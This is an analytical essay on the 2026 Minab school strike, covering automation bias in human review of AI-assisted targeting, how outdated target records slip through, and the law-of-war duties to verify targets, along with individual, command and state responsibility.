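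Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found that radiologists probably miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Fleck and Mitroff had doubted that rarity had much effect on radiologists, who usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Over nine months, Evans and colleagues added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work, slowly enough that only about 1 percent of all scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent. The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, but Evans and colleagues reasonably point out that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

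Expertise may offer little protection against missing rare errors. *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* found no significant difference in miss rates between forensic trainees and novices. Results from laboratory volunteers may therefore apply better to targeting staff in research on rare errors than in research on wrong advice.

Even so, the radiologists had an advantage, because the cancer was in the image. A reviewer who has only a picture from 2012 could not find the clinic in it, however long they looked. Experts can also overlook something obvious if they are looking for something else. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes an experiment in which his group put a picture of a gorilla into a set of chest scans. Only four of 24 radiologists searching for signs of lung cancer reported it. An analyst counting the houses around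 a target could similarly miss a playground inside it.

### How many old records an aid must flag

An aid that flags some stale records can make reviewers less careful with the rest. In an invented example, a reviewer working alone catches 90 percent of stale records. With an aid, the same reviewer catches all the stale records it flags but only 60 percent of those it doesn't flag.

If the aid flags a share f of the stale records, the reviewer catches all of those and 60 percent of the others, for a total of f + 0.6(1 − f), or 0.6 + 0.4f. The aid reduces misses only if this total exceeds 0.9, the share the reviewer catches without it, which requires f to be greater than 0.75. An aid that flags half of the stale records would double the number that get through.

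The table gives the results for 1,000 stale records. The last column shows the results if the reviewer acts on only 95 percent of the flags and dismisses the rest. Without the aid, the reviewer would miss 100 of these records.

| Share of stale records flagged | Missed if the reviewer acts on every flag | Missed if the reviewer acts on 95% of flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 400 |
| 50% | 200 | 225 |
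| 75% | 100 | 138 |
| 80% | 80 | 120 |
| 90% | 40 | 85 |

The image-comparison program in the earlier example flagged 80 percent of stale records. Here it would reduce the misses from 100 to 80 if staff acted on every flag, but raise them to 120 if they dismissed one flag in 20. That many dismissals would not be surprising, because the program raised 97 false alarms for every 27 correct flags. If staff acted on only 90 percent of flags, no aid could outperform the reviewer working alone, even one that flagged every stale record. Reports that officials bypassed warnings about old Iranian intelligence suggest that dismissed flags are a real danger.

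The share of stale records an aid must flag to be an improvement depends heavily on how well reviewers do without it. If hurried staff catch only 50 percent of stale records on their own, and 40 percent of those an aid fails to flag, the aid is an improvement if it flags more than about 17 percent of them. An imperfect aid is therefore most likely to do harm where people were checking carefully before they had it.

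Designers could also try to keep reviewers alert when the aid raises no flag. If reviewers still caught 90 percent of the unflagged stale records, every additional record the aid flagged would be a gain. Telling users when the aid has no recent evidence to compare could help, because they would then be less likely to read a missing flag as approval.

### Patriot crews and the Lavender accounts

The Patriot, an American air defense system, identifies aircraft and missiles by radar. Its maker, Raytheon, has described its operations as automated, with a person able to override them, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of 11 Patriot launches shot down allied aircraft, Breaking Defense reports. They hit a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

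Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and grew worse because the units usually relied on automated settings. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew "is a de facto fully automated system". CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS combat system and concludes that organizations can use the same technology differently, depending on their training and doctrine.

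The Patriot crews made errors of commission, acting on a wrong identification from the machine when they had very little time. Staff reviewing a planned target normally have more time, and the software may be repeating what a human analyst wrote years before. The Patriot cases are therefore less useful for explaining Minab than for showing that a person with the power to overrule a machine may not use it.

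Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza, is closer to an AI targeting aid. It marked as many as 37,000 people as potential targets because of their apparent links to Hamas, according to Airwars. One Israeli intelligence source said he spent "20 seconds" on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and felt he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

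In accounts published by the Israeli magazine +972 in 2024, officers also described delays between locating a man at home and bombing the house. Sometimes he had left by then. A person's location can go out of date within an hour, so even a careful review of the original recommendation would not have prevented this error without another check just before the strike.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts examined targets independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably wrong. Drawing on a Washington Post investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

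The officers' accounts are anonymous, and outsiders can't tell how typical the 20 seconds were. The accounts also don't show whether officers trusted the machine too much, which is called automation bias, or were obeying orders to approve targets quickly. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British policy institute, fears automation bias could turn target approval into "a mere formality". Orders could do the same, even if the officers knew the review was worthless. Training could help reduce automation bias but would do little about the orders.

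### Errors without AI, and too much distrust

People made the Belgrade mistake without any AI, so removing targeting aids would not remove the danger. But the reviewers did make an error of omission with an ordinary database when they relied on a search that turned up no embassy. A modern aid could encourage the same error for many more targets at once, and its users may expect more of it than anyone expected of a database search in 1999.

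People can also trust machines too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

Their own experiment is weaker evidence of such distrust than it appears. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of the easier rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. But the totals behind these percentages match the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they probably include many rounds in which a person's first answer was already right and the advice matched it. Keeping a right answer doesn't show distrust, so the true rate of distrust is unclear.

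Distrust would still do harm when records are outdated, because staff who doubt the aid may dismiss the only warning that could have saved a building. The same person could trust the aid too much when it gives no warning and too little when it gives one.

### Training, explanations and second looks

The West Point results are consistent with training reducing automation bias, but they don't prove it. Cadets differ from other young people in many ways, and AI advanced rapidly in the three years between the two surveys. Horowitz and Kahn's results also suggest that a short introduction to AI could make people more reliant on it. It would probably be more useful to train staff on specific failures, for example by showing them a high-confidence recommendation based on a ten-year-old entry and having them find out what is wrong.

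Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti which found that explanations from AI software can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation such as "This building stands inside a naval compound and has a naval function code" could also describe the software's reasoning accurately while making a target based on an outdated record more convincing.

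The same review found that the most effective designs get users to verify the software's output independently. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the display a person had not looked at. Studies of adding a second reviewer have had mixed results. A forced second look may therefore achieve little unless the reviewer also has to open a recent picture.

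Planting test cases has worked better in the laboratory. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes. Ts appeared in only 10 percent of the displays, but students found more of them when the researchers added displays with a known T and pointed it out afterwards. Airport screening systems similarly project fake weapons into images of passengers' bags. A command could plant known stale records among its proposed targets if it could reliably keep them off the strike list.

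In a further experiment with two kinds of target, however, the benefit of planting targets depended on how often the researchers planted each kind. Reviewers who practiced on barracks that had become schools might therefore still miss a warehouse that had become a shelter. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each scan.

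Another idea is to make reviewers feel responsible for the result. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this with airline pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Pilots also tended to remember seeing evidence that they expected but that wasn't there. A reviewer could likewise honestly remember checking a recent picture they never opened, which is another reason to have reviewers record their evidence before they approve a target.

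## The legal duty to verify a target

Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake about a target can violate the law of war even if the attacker took all feasible precautions. An attacker who could easily have checked but did not has a much weaker excuse, so most of the legal argument about Minab concerns what planners could have done before 28 February.

### The treaty rules and the American position

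The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Four of its provisions matter most when a target record is out of date. The last column applies them to the invented example of a workshop that became a clinic.

| Provision | What it requires | The former workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57(1) | Constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations | Covers the people who prepare the attack as well as those who fire |
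| Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | Someone must find out what people use the building for now |
| Article 57(2)(b) | Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military | The crew must stop if a drone shows patients at the gate |
| Article 52(3) | In case of doubt, attackers must presume that a building normally used by civilians is not serving the enemy's forces | Planners who suspect a clinic must treat it as one |

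The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the treaty. But the rules on precautions are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they join a treaty, and Washington accepts this, according to Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*

The United States took longer to accept the presumption of civilian status. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, its legal guide for the armed forces, used to deny that customary law included this presumption. Since a revision in July 2023, the manual has recognized a "legal duty to presume" that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

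This presumption would probably not have saved the school. Planners who read an old record of a naval building have information indicating a military objective, and nothing in the record gives them reason to doubt it. Orenstein (2026), a retired US Army lawyer, argues in *When Intelligence Fails*, an analysis for Just Security, that a working primary school falls squarely within the presumption. That is right about the building, but the presumption can only guide people who suspect that a building might be a school. The duty to verify matters more for stale records, because it applies before anyone has doubts.

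### What counts as feasible

Many lawyers rely on the International Committee of the Red Cross's commentary on the treaty. Natali Gbele explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that the commentary defines "feasible" as what is practicable or possible at the time and in the circumstances. What is feasible depends on the information, time and technical means the attacker has. A force with satellites and weeks to plan therefore has to do more to verify a target than a platoon under fire.

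The Pentagon's manual sets a fairly lenient standard. Attackers must judge in good faith on the information they have at the time, and "mere poor military judgment" is not by itself a breach. Kumar notes that Australia, France, the Netherlands and others expect more, including accurate intelligence about protected places before an attack. Gbele cites a report from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. According to that report, commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. On this view, leaders can fail in their duty years before a strike by letting the records go out of date.

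Lawyers usually test a decision by asking what a reasonable commander would have done in the same position, without the benefit of hindsight. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026), a retired legal officer of Britain's Royal Air Force, insists that investigators must judge planners on the information available to them at the time. But Boothby adds that attackers must first obtain as much relevant information as possible. Without this duty, a commander could excuse almost any mistake by failing to gather information.

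The law doesn't set a percentage of certainty that a commander must reach. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue against a single threshold. That leaves a lot to judgment, but the judgment doesn't have to favor the attacker. If planners could get a new picture of the workshop in two hours without risk, they would have little reason to settle for "probably military". According to *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, a reasonable decision depends on a fair evaluation of the sources, the remaining uncertainties and other possible explanations. The commander in the workshop case would need to be told that an analyst had inferred the building's function from trucks photographed in 2012.

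Judging targets one at a time can also hide a problem with the list. In the earlier illustration, a commander might reasonably believe any one of the seven-year-old records, but it may still be unreasonable to attack the whole list without further checks, because about 34 of the 1,000 records were stale. The duty of constant care addresses this problem better than the rule on verifying a particular target, because it covers the whole operation.

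What is feasible also depends on rank. A targeteer can't postpone the opening of a war or hire more analysts, but a four-star commander or a defense secretary may be able to. Kumar quotes commentators who conclude that the duty to gather information can extend up the chain of command "to potentially the highest levels". If a targeteer had no time to check the Minab entry because senior leaders had cut the staff, those leaders could be the ones who breached the duty.

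### When one office has the correction and another does not

The reported 2019 note about the Minab school was in a tool with no link to the authoritative database. Whether it counts as available information is a hard question that no court appears to have settled.

Article 57(2) applies to the people who plan or decide on an attack. If the planners could not open the tool or had never heard of it, even a careful one would have missed the note. But the analyst worked for the same government as the planners. If "available" covered only what reached a planner's screen, then the worse an armed force was organized, the lighter its duty would be.

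Whether the note was available should probably be judged separately for the planner and for the state. For the planner, it depends on whether ordinary diligence would have turned up the note, given the access and time they had. For the United States, the note should count as available, since the government had almost seven years to link the two systems. There is also some support for placing a duty on intelligence agencies. Margulies (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites Asaf Lubin's work on their duty to provide sound and comprehensive information. An agency could then be at fault even if the planners who trusted it were not.

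A defender of the planners could reply that any large intelligence service has stray notes contradicting its records, that many of those notes are wrong, and that investigators who start from a destroyed school will naturally find the one that was right. This is a serious objection to blaming the planners on the basis of a single note, but it is weaker if people knew the whole database was unreliable.

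*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) describes a Sky documentary in which a former DIA target analyst alleged that many target records went years without review, although internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. The analyst also said that staff routinely warned senior personnel, who regarded the level of upkeep as acceptable. An entry that still showed the Minab compound as it was before October 2016 would have been overdue for review by October 2021, even under the five-year limit, unless somebody had revalidated it without noticing the school.

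Woodcock and Dorsey conclude that the analysts' warnings suggest commanders should have known of the risk. This inference is a little hasty, because the analysts and commanders worked in different organizations, and Woodcock and Dorsey accept that poor communication between military organizations is an old problem. Both databases also reportedly displayed warnings about Iranian targets, which would help support their conclusion. Staff who saw those warnings had a reason to check even without the 2019 note.

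### Planned strikes and sudden ones

Haste is a better excuse for some targets than for others. If a crew sees a missile launcher preparing to fire, waiting for another picture could get people killed, and the launcher may be gone in ten minutes. The only feasible checks may be to look through the aircraft's sensors and consult the no-strike list.

None of this applied to the building in Minab. Orenstein stresses that it was a fixed site in an area the United States could observe, and that its conversion was visible in unclassified satellite images. Boothby points to the long military build-up before the war, which gave planners "every incentive and opportunity" to choose the first day's targets carefully.

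Planners of strikes on fixed targets can also run short of time, as CENTCOM's staff reportedly did after the president's late request for a larger opening assault. The need for surprise might excuse a limited check on an air defense radar, but it would hardly excuse one on a supposed naval office. Leaving an unchecked target off the first day's list is a feasible precaution.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues after the attack begins. Boothby wants the inquiry to establish whether the weapon had a camera that would have let an operator see the school and divert the missile. Orenstein asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first hit, before the later missiles struck. Orenstein was relying on early reports of three missiles, with enough time between them for the school to phone parents. If the gap was under a minute, as one survivor thought, planners had to do all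 the checking before launch.

### Three claims about AI

Some lawyers think AI raises the standard because it makes checking easier. Margulies has argued that constant care includes efforts to use new technology, such as AI, to give planners more information. This view follows fairly directly from the meaning of "feasible". If a program can compare old and new pictures of every fixed target overnight, an attacker who has that program can't call the comparison impracticable.

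Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, applies the same reasoning to the software's settings in the institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). She explains that targeting platforms can flag the age of data and prompt users to check further. Failing to configure them properly would then be a breach in itself. This argument is persuasive if Maven had such functions, but public descriptions of the system don't establish whether it did.

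Gbele thinks AI also adds to the duty because commanders must assess the reliability of the software that filters their intelligence. An aid may therefore make one check easy but create another that is quite difficult. The law would also not require anyone to use a tool that made matters worse, such as an image-comparison program that missed so many changes that reviewers did better without it.

The opposite claim is that AI reduces how much verification is feasible, because events move faster and reviewers have less time for each target. Woodcock and Dorsey don't defend this claim, but they warn that once militaries treat a very fast campaign as normal, they may gradually come to judge "feasible" and "reasonable" by what people can manage at that speed. They cite reports of about 5,000 targets attacked in 96 hours early in the war, or 52 an hour. Gbele gives nearly 2,000 for the first four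 days, or 21 an hour, which fits better with CENTCOM's total of 5,500 after 11 days.

Either pace would leave little time for a careful check, but the commanders helped to set it. The law allows for time pressure that the enemy creates. It would be odd to allow equally for pressure that commanders create by adding more targets than their staff can check, since an attacker could then reduce its duty to verify by buying faster software. The claim that time was short has some force for a mobile launcher that an aid has just found, but very little for a school building that had stood on the same spot for decades.

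A third view is that AI changes nothing, because the duty stays with people. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* points out that the law of war does not prohibit AI as such, and Orenstein argues that nobody can delegate legal responsibility for verification to an algorithm. In a memo to CENTCOM on 26 May, Admiral Cooper similarly told forces to distinguish between fighters and civilians in every target nomination and every strike, and he made no separate rule for targets that software had recommended (Breaking Defense, *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians*, 2026).

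This third view is correct about who has the duty, and the wording of the rule is the same with or without AI. But a duty to do "everything feasible" requires more when better tools become available, as it did when satellites made it possible to look at a town without flying over it. The first claim is therefore right about what the rule now requires of a force that has these tools. A person who merely approves what the software displays has not verified anything. Gbele argues that having a human present is not enough to meet a commander's duty if opaque or poorly tested systems supply the information.

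The Red Cross accepts that AI decision aids may help commanders comply with the law, and it does not call for a ban on them. It wants them to support human judgment instead of replacing it in decisions that put lives at risk. This position is close to the third view, but adds the condition that the person must have enough time and information to exercise judgment.

### Precautions at Minab

On 12 March, twelve days after the strike, Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch argued that the US military "clearly did not" take all feasible precautions. Her statement, in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), relied on The New York Times' account of the preliminary inquiry. Two weeks later the group told the UN Human Rights Council that the United States "appears" not to have taken those precautions. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because outsiders had not seen what the planners checked.

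For *USA/Iran*, Amnesty International researchers studied more than 30 satellite images of the site. Two images, taken on school days between 2023 and 2025, show people outside the school's entrances. *USA/Iran* argues that if journalists and other outsiders could quickly confirm that the school was separate from the base, the US military could certainly have done so. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the outsiders knew which building to examine and the planners had about 1,000 targets. But it shows that a short look at this building would probably have been enough to confirm that it was separate.

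Rona (2026) also lists a visual inspection as the first precaution in *The Iranian School Strike*. Rona, a law professor who used to work for the Red Cross, thinks the attack "almost certainly" violated the duty to take precautions but doubts that it violated the rule of distinction, assuming the attackers honestly believed the building was military. Orenstein is stricter on distinction and thinks a strike on a building that is actually civilian violates the rule on its face, although the United States accepts a reasonable belief held in good faith. The two lawyers largely agree on precautions, because a failure to verify is a separate breach whatever the attackers believed.

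More than 100 experts wrote in Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026) that the school strike likely broke the law. Several former Senior Law of War Advisors to the US Army replied in Just Security's *In Response to the Letter by International Law Experts* that it was too early for that conclusion. They accept that relying on the intelligence may have been unreasonable, but argue that nobody had explained why the planners or the commander should have distrusted it. They also quote the Red Cross commentary, according to which people planning a long-range attack "cannot be expected to have personal knowledge" of the target.

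The former advisers are right that a bad result doesn't prove a bad decision. But as Gbele notes, under the same commentary, commanders are still responsible for assessing whether their information is reliable. The age of a record is a reason to question it, even if nobody has complained about it. If CNN's sources are correct that officials bypassed repeated warnings about old intelligence, the planners had a reason to distrust the records, though the advisers found none.

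Lawfire's *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026), a post on a military law blog at Duke University, offers a more specific defense. An analyst might have taken the new wall around the building as a sign that it was still a headquarters, rather than that it had become civilian, because American bases in the Middle East had interior blast walls to protect important buildings.

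That is plausible if the analyst saw only the wall, but it doesn't explain the three entrances from outside the base, the football pitch or the pink and blue paint. At best, the wall made the building ambiguous, and an analyst who finds a building ambiguous should look again. No one has reported that a planner saw the wall and reasoned this way. Investigators should judge the check that planners made, if they made one.

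Boothby and Amnesty both fault Iran for putting a school beside a military base, because defenders must also take feasible steps to keep civilians away from military targets. Iran's failure does not release the attacker from its own duties. Amnesty also says that planners could have struck at night as a precaution if they had known about the school. A night strike would have spared the children even with the record uncorrected, but nobody would have chosen night to protect them while the record described a naval building.

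On the published evidence, the United States probably breached its duty to verify the target. According to Rona's (2026) summary in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, the UN mission went further and found that the attack was indiscriminate and resulted from a reckless failure to verify the target. The case against any particular planner is weaker because it depends on what that person saw, what they could have looked up and what they had time to do. The Pentagon could still rebut the charge with records showing that someone examined a recent picture of the building before the strike and had a sound reason to think it was military.

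## Legal responsibility of individuals, commanders and states

The United States can breach its duty to verify a target even if no American commits a crime. The duty binds the state, and a court can judge the state's conduct by what a competent armed force would have checked. A criminal conviction, however, requires proof of what a particular person knew or intended. The Asser Institute explains that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, though a gross failure can be evidence of a guilty state of mind.

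An outdated record helps the defense because it is evidence of what the attacker probably believed. A planner who relies on an old entry listing a building as a vehicle workshop normally thinks it is still one. How far that belief excuses the attacker depends on the kind of case.

### Intent and mistake of fact

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), has the strictest rules on intent. Article 8 makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, civilian objects, or schools and hospitals that are not military objectives. It is also a crime to launch an attack knowing that the incidental harm to civilians will be clearly excessive.

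Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires both intent and knowledge, unless another rule provides otherwise. A person knows of a circumstance, such as a building being a clinic, if they are aware of it. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it removes the state of mind that the crime requires.

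The planner who attacked the former workshop meant to fire and to destroy the building, but did not know it was a clinic and so lacked the required knowledge. Article 32 does not require the mistake to be reasonable, so a sincere belief counts just as much if it is based on only a glance at an old record. Judges may still doubt that the belief was sincere if the grounds for it were very poor. A planner who knew about the clinic but thought the law allowed the attack would have made a mistake of law, which is generally no excuse.

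German prosecutors faced a similar question after a German colonel called in an air strike on two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz in 2009. The bombs killed dozens of civilians. Prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because the colonel had believed that only insurgents were at the tankers.

Under the Rome Statute, even a planner who had doubts might escape conviction. In 2009, in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, ICC judges held that Article 30 does not cover people who merely foresee a result as possible and accept the risk. A planner who saw a warning about the workshop's record and attacked anyway would probably fall into that group.

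### The wider "wilful" standard

Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal interpreted that word in the case of Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose forces had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. The judges decided that it includes recklessness but not negligence. A reckless attacker knows of a serious risk of hitting civilians and accepts it, while a negligent one never thinks about a risk that a careful person would have considered.

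The judges also wrote that prosecutors must show the attacker was aware, or should have been aware, that the victims were civilians. "Should have been aware" sounds like negligence, so the boundary is less clear than the definition suggests.

The Irish Centre for Human Rights' *Education under attack during conflict* (2026) concludes that the Minab strike would be a war crime if it was intentional, and notes that recklessness has also been considered an appropriate standard. If CNN's sources are right that officials bypassed repeated warnings about old intelligence, those officials may have been reckless. A targeteer who never saw a warning was at most negligent. Since the United States is not a party to the Protocol, a prosecutor relying on recklessness would also have to show that this standard is part of customary law.

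The Asser Institute goes further, arguing that the failure at Minab was so apparent that it would be hard to deny that the targeteers either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. This inference is too quick, because staff working through 1,000 targets can overlook something obvious without consciously accepting any risk. Lawfare asks only that the military's investigators consider whether the recklessness met the standard of criminal intent for war crimes.

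### Dereliction of duty

American military law offers a lesser charge that does not require intent to hit a school. *Minab revisited* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2026) calls Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice a more realistic route to individual accountability than the Rome Statute. To prove dereliction under Article 92, prosecutors must show that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, willfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. Neglect that leads to a death can bring up to 18 months' confinement. Someone who tried to perform the duty but lacked the ability has a defense.

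If a command's rules required targets to be removed from the list once their intelligence reached a certain age, prosecutors can use the date on an old record to show that somebody missed a specific duty. They would still have to show whose duty it was, and that the person had the time and access to carry it out. A targeteer could argue that there was no time because superiors had ordered hundreds of new targets by morning.

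The people who neglected the record earlier are harder to prosecute. Most offenses under the code have a five-year time limit, so an officer who mishandled the reported 2019 note about the school could probably no longer face a court-martial for it. Many intelligence analysts are civilians, and the code rarely covers them. Their agencies can reprimand or dismiss them, as the CIA did after the Belgrade bombing.

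The table applies the three standards to a planner in the invented workshop case.

| What the planner knew | Rome Statute | Yugoslavia tribunal's standard | Dereliction of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the building was a clinic | War crime | War crime | Yes |
| Saw a warning about the record and attacked without checking | Probably no crime | War crime if the planner knew the risk was serious | Yes, if the planner had a duty to check |
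| Never noticed how old the record was | No crime | Probably no crime | Yes, if the rules required a check |
| Made every required check and still believed the record | No crime | No crime | No |

### Command responsibility

A commander who orders an attack is judged on that decision under the same rules as anyone else. Command responsibility is an additional rule that makes commanders answer for crimes committed by their forces. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, prosecutors must prove four things about a military commander:

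- The people who committed the crime were under the commander's effective control.
- They committed a crime that the court can try.
- The commander knew about it, or should have known in the circumstances at the time.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime, or to punish it or refer it for prosecution.

The phrase "should have known" refers to subordinates' crimes, so it does not cover a commander who merely should have known that the target was a school. If the targeteer honestly believed the old record, the targeteer committed no crime under the statute, and the commander is not liable under this rule, however careless the headquarters was.

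Command responsibility would fit better if subordinates had been reckless and a court accepted recklessness as enough. If target staff regularly dismissed warnings about old records, and their commander heard about it and let them continue, the commander could be responsible for failing to stop them. However, the head of CENTCOM does not command the DIA's analysts, so he would not control neglect inside that agency.

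The defense secretary has authority over both organizations, but Article 28 generally requires proof that civilian superiors knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, not just that they should have known. The University of Western Australia's *Six months into the US‑Iran war, will there be any accountability* quotes Defense Secretary Hegseth's complaint about "stupid rules of engagement". A prosecutor might use the remark to argue that Hegseth tolerated carelessness, but it does not show that anyone had told him about outdated target records.

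### The 2000 review of the Belgrade bombing

The Yugoslavia tribunal had jurisdiction over NATO's 1999 campaign, and its prosecutor asked a committee to advise whether to investigate. In its 2000 report, the committee accepted that the Chinese embassy was a civilian building. It treated intention or recklessness, not simple negligence, as the state of mind required for an unlawful attack. It still advised against investigating the embassy bombing, and the prosecutor did not open an investigation.

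The committee thought the aircrew should bear no responsibility for having the wrong target. It also thought that holding senior leaders criminally responsible would be inappropriate, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information.

The first conclusion is hard to dispute, because a bomber crew at night could not have identified the building. The second is fair if the leaders had no reason for doubt, but the committee did little to find out whether they did. It worked mostly from public documents, and NATO answered its questions only in general terms.

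By this reasoning, only officials of the other agency, the CIA, could still be criminally responsible. The committee did not assess whether they had committed a crime. By the CIA's own account, they did their map work carelessly but sincerely believed it. That is negligence, so a prosecutor would probably have had no case against them either. Since the crew had relied on the planners and senior leaders had relied on the CIA, probably nobody was criminally responsible for the three deaths.

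That result is defensible in criminal law, which normally reserves its heaviest punishments for people who knew the risk they were taking. It would be a poor reason to rule out every other form of responsibility.

The excuse given to the leaders in 1999 may not apply to Minab. If CENTCOM staff saw warnings that the Iranian records needed checking, they had notice that the information they were given might be wrong. The DIA is also part of the Defense Department, so a defense secretary can't treat it as an outside agency, as Pentagon leaders could treat the CIA. It would be even stranger to extend the excuse to leaders who relied on software, since the committee could at least point to other people who had made the mistake.

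CENTCOM's defenders could also use the committee's argument that a few failures do not necessarily show that precautions are inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases. One school among 1,000 targets would be a failure rate of 0.1 percent. But nobody outside the military knows how many of the other targets were mistakes, and reports that records went unreviewed for years suggest a problem with the whole system.

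### The UN mission's finding on Minab

The Human Rights Council created the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran in 2022 to investigate the crackdown on protests there. Its September 2026 report (A/HRC/63/61) covers Iran's conduct and two American strikes. According to YAC News, the mission interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, videos, photographs, weapons analysis and official Iranian statements. Not all of the interviews would have concerned Minab.

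The mission also drew on the work of civil society groups. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as saying that these groups considered the most likely explanation for the strike to be failed verification, including reliance on outdated intelligence.

In its 2025 report, the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran described its standard of proof as "reasonable grounds to believe", the usual one for UN investigations. The ICC uses the same phrase for issuing an arrest warrant, but a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is much harder to meet. The mission can't bring criminal cases itself, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes* (2026).

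Paragraph 126 of the UN report, as quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), names the crime as "launching an indiscriminate attack" that harms civilians or civilian objects. Anzalone's account of the report says that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building", which could suggest a different crime, directing an attack at a civilian object. Iran's Foreign Ministry puts the Minab strike in that category, listing it under "directing attacks" in its own list of alleged war crimes.

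The mission found that the missiles were aimed at the building, but this does not mean the attackers knew it was a school. The mission concluded that the United States had acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". It used the Yugoslavia tribunal's broader standard, so it did not need to show that anyone wanted to hit a school.

### Can a precise strike be indiscriminate?

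Human Rights Watch explains that the legal definition of an indiscriminate attack includes any attack that is not directed at a specific military objective. The mission appears to argue that the strike met this definition because the school was not a military objective and the United States had not done everything feasible to find out whether it was. According to The Jerusalem Post, the mission found that the United States fired while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and was reckless about that possibility. On this reasoning, an attack with a guided missile can be indiscriminate if the people firing it don't properly know what they are firing at.

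This makes sense for an attacker who picks coordinates almost at random, but it is less convincing for one who has a record, however old, describing the building as military. The planners at Minab seem to have chosen a specific building and been wrong about it. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had hit 12 other structures in the adjacent compound, which also suggests that planners chose the buildings one by one. It would be more natural to describe the strike as directing an attack at a civilian object, although under the Rome Statute that charge would require knowledge that the object was civilian.

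The Rome Statute has no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, so an ICC prosecutor could not bring the charge as the mission worded it. The nearest grave breach in Additional Protocol I requires knowledge that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm. The mission's wording is closer to a broader crime that the Red Cross lists in its study of customary law.

Another difficulty is that the mission attributed the recklessness to the United States, while a criminal court would have to find that a particular person was aware of the risk. One analyst may have known about the school, another official may have seen a general warning, and the officer who approved the strike may have known about neither. Their combined knowledge can show that the organization was badly run, but not that any one of them was reckless.

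The risk also depends on whether one looks at a single target or the whole list. In the earlier illustration, 34 of 1,000 seven-year-old records were stale. If one in ten of those buildings had become civilian, the chance that any particular target was civilian would be only 0.34 percent, which few courts would call substantial. But the chance that the list contained at least one civilian building would be 1 − (1 − 0.0034)^1000, or about 97 percent. A commander who understood these figures would expect to hit a civilian building somewhere on the list. The law on war crimes has no settled way to deal with this, because guilt usually depends on what a person believed about a particular attack.

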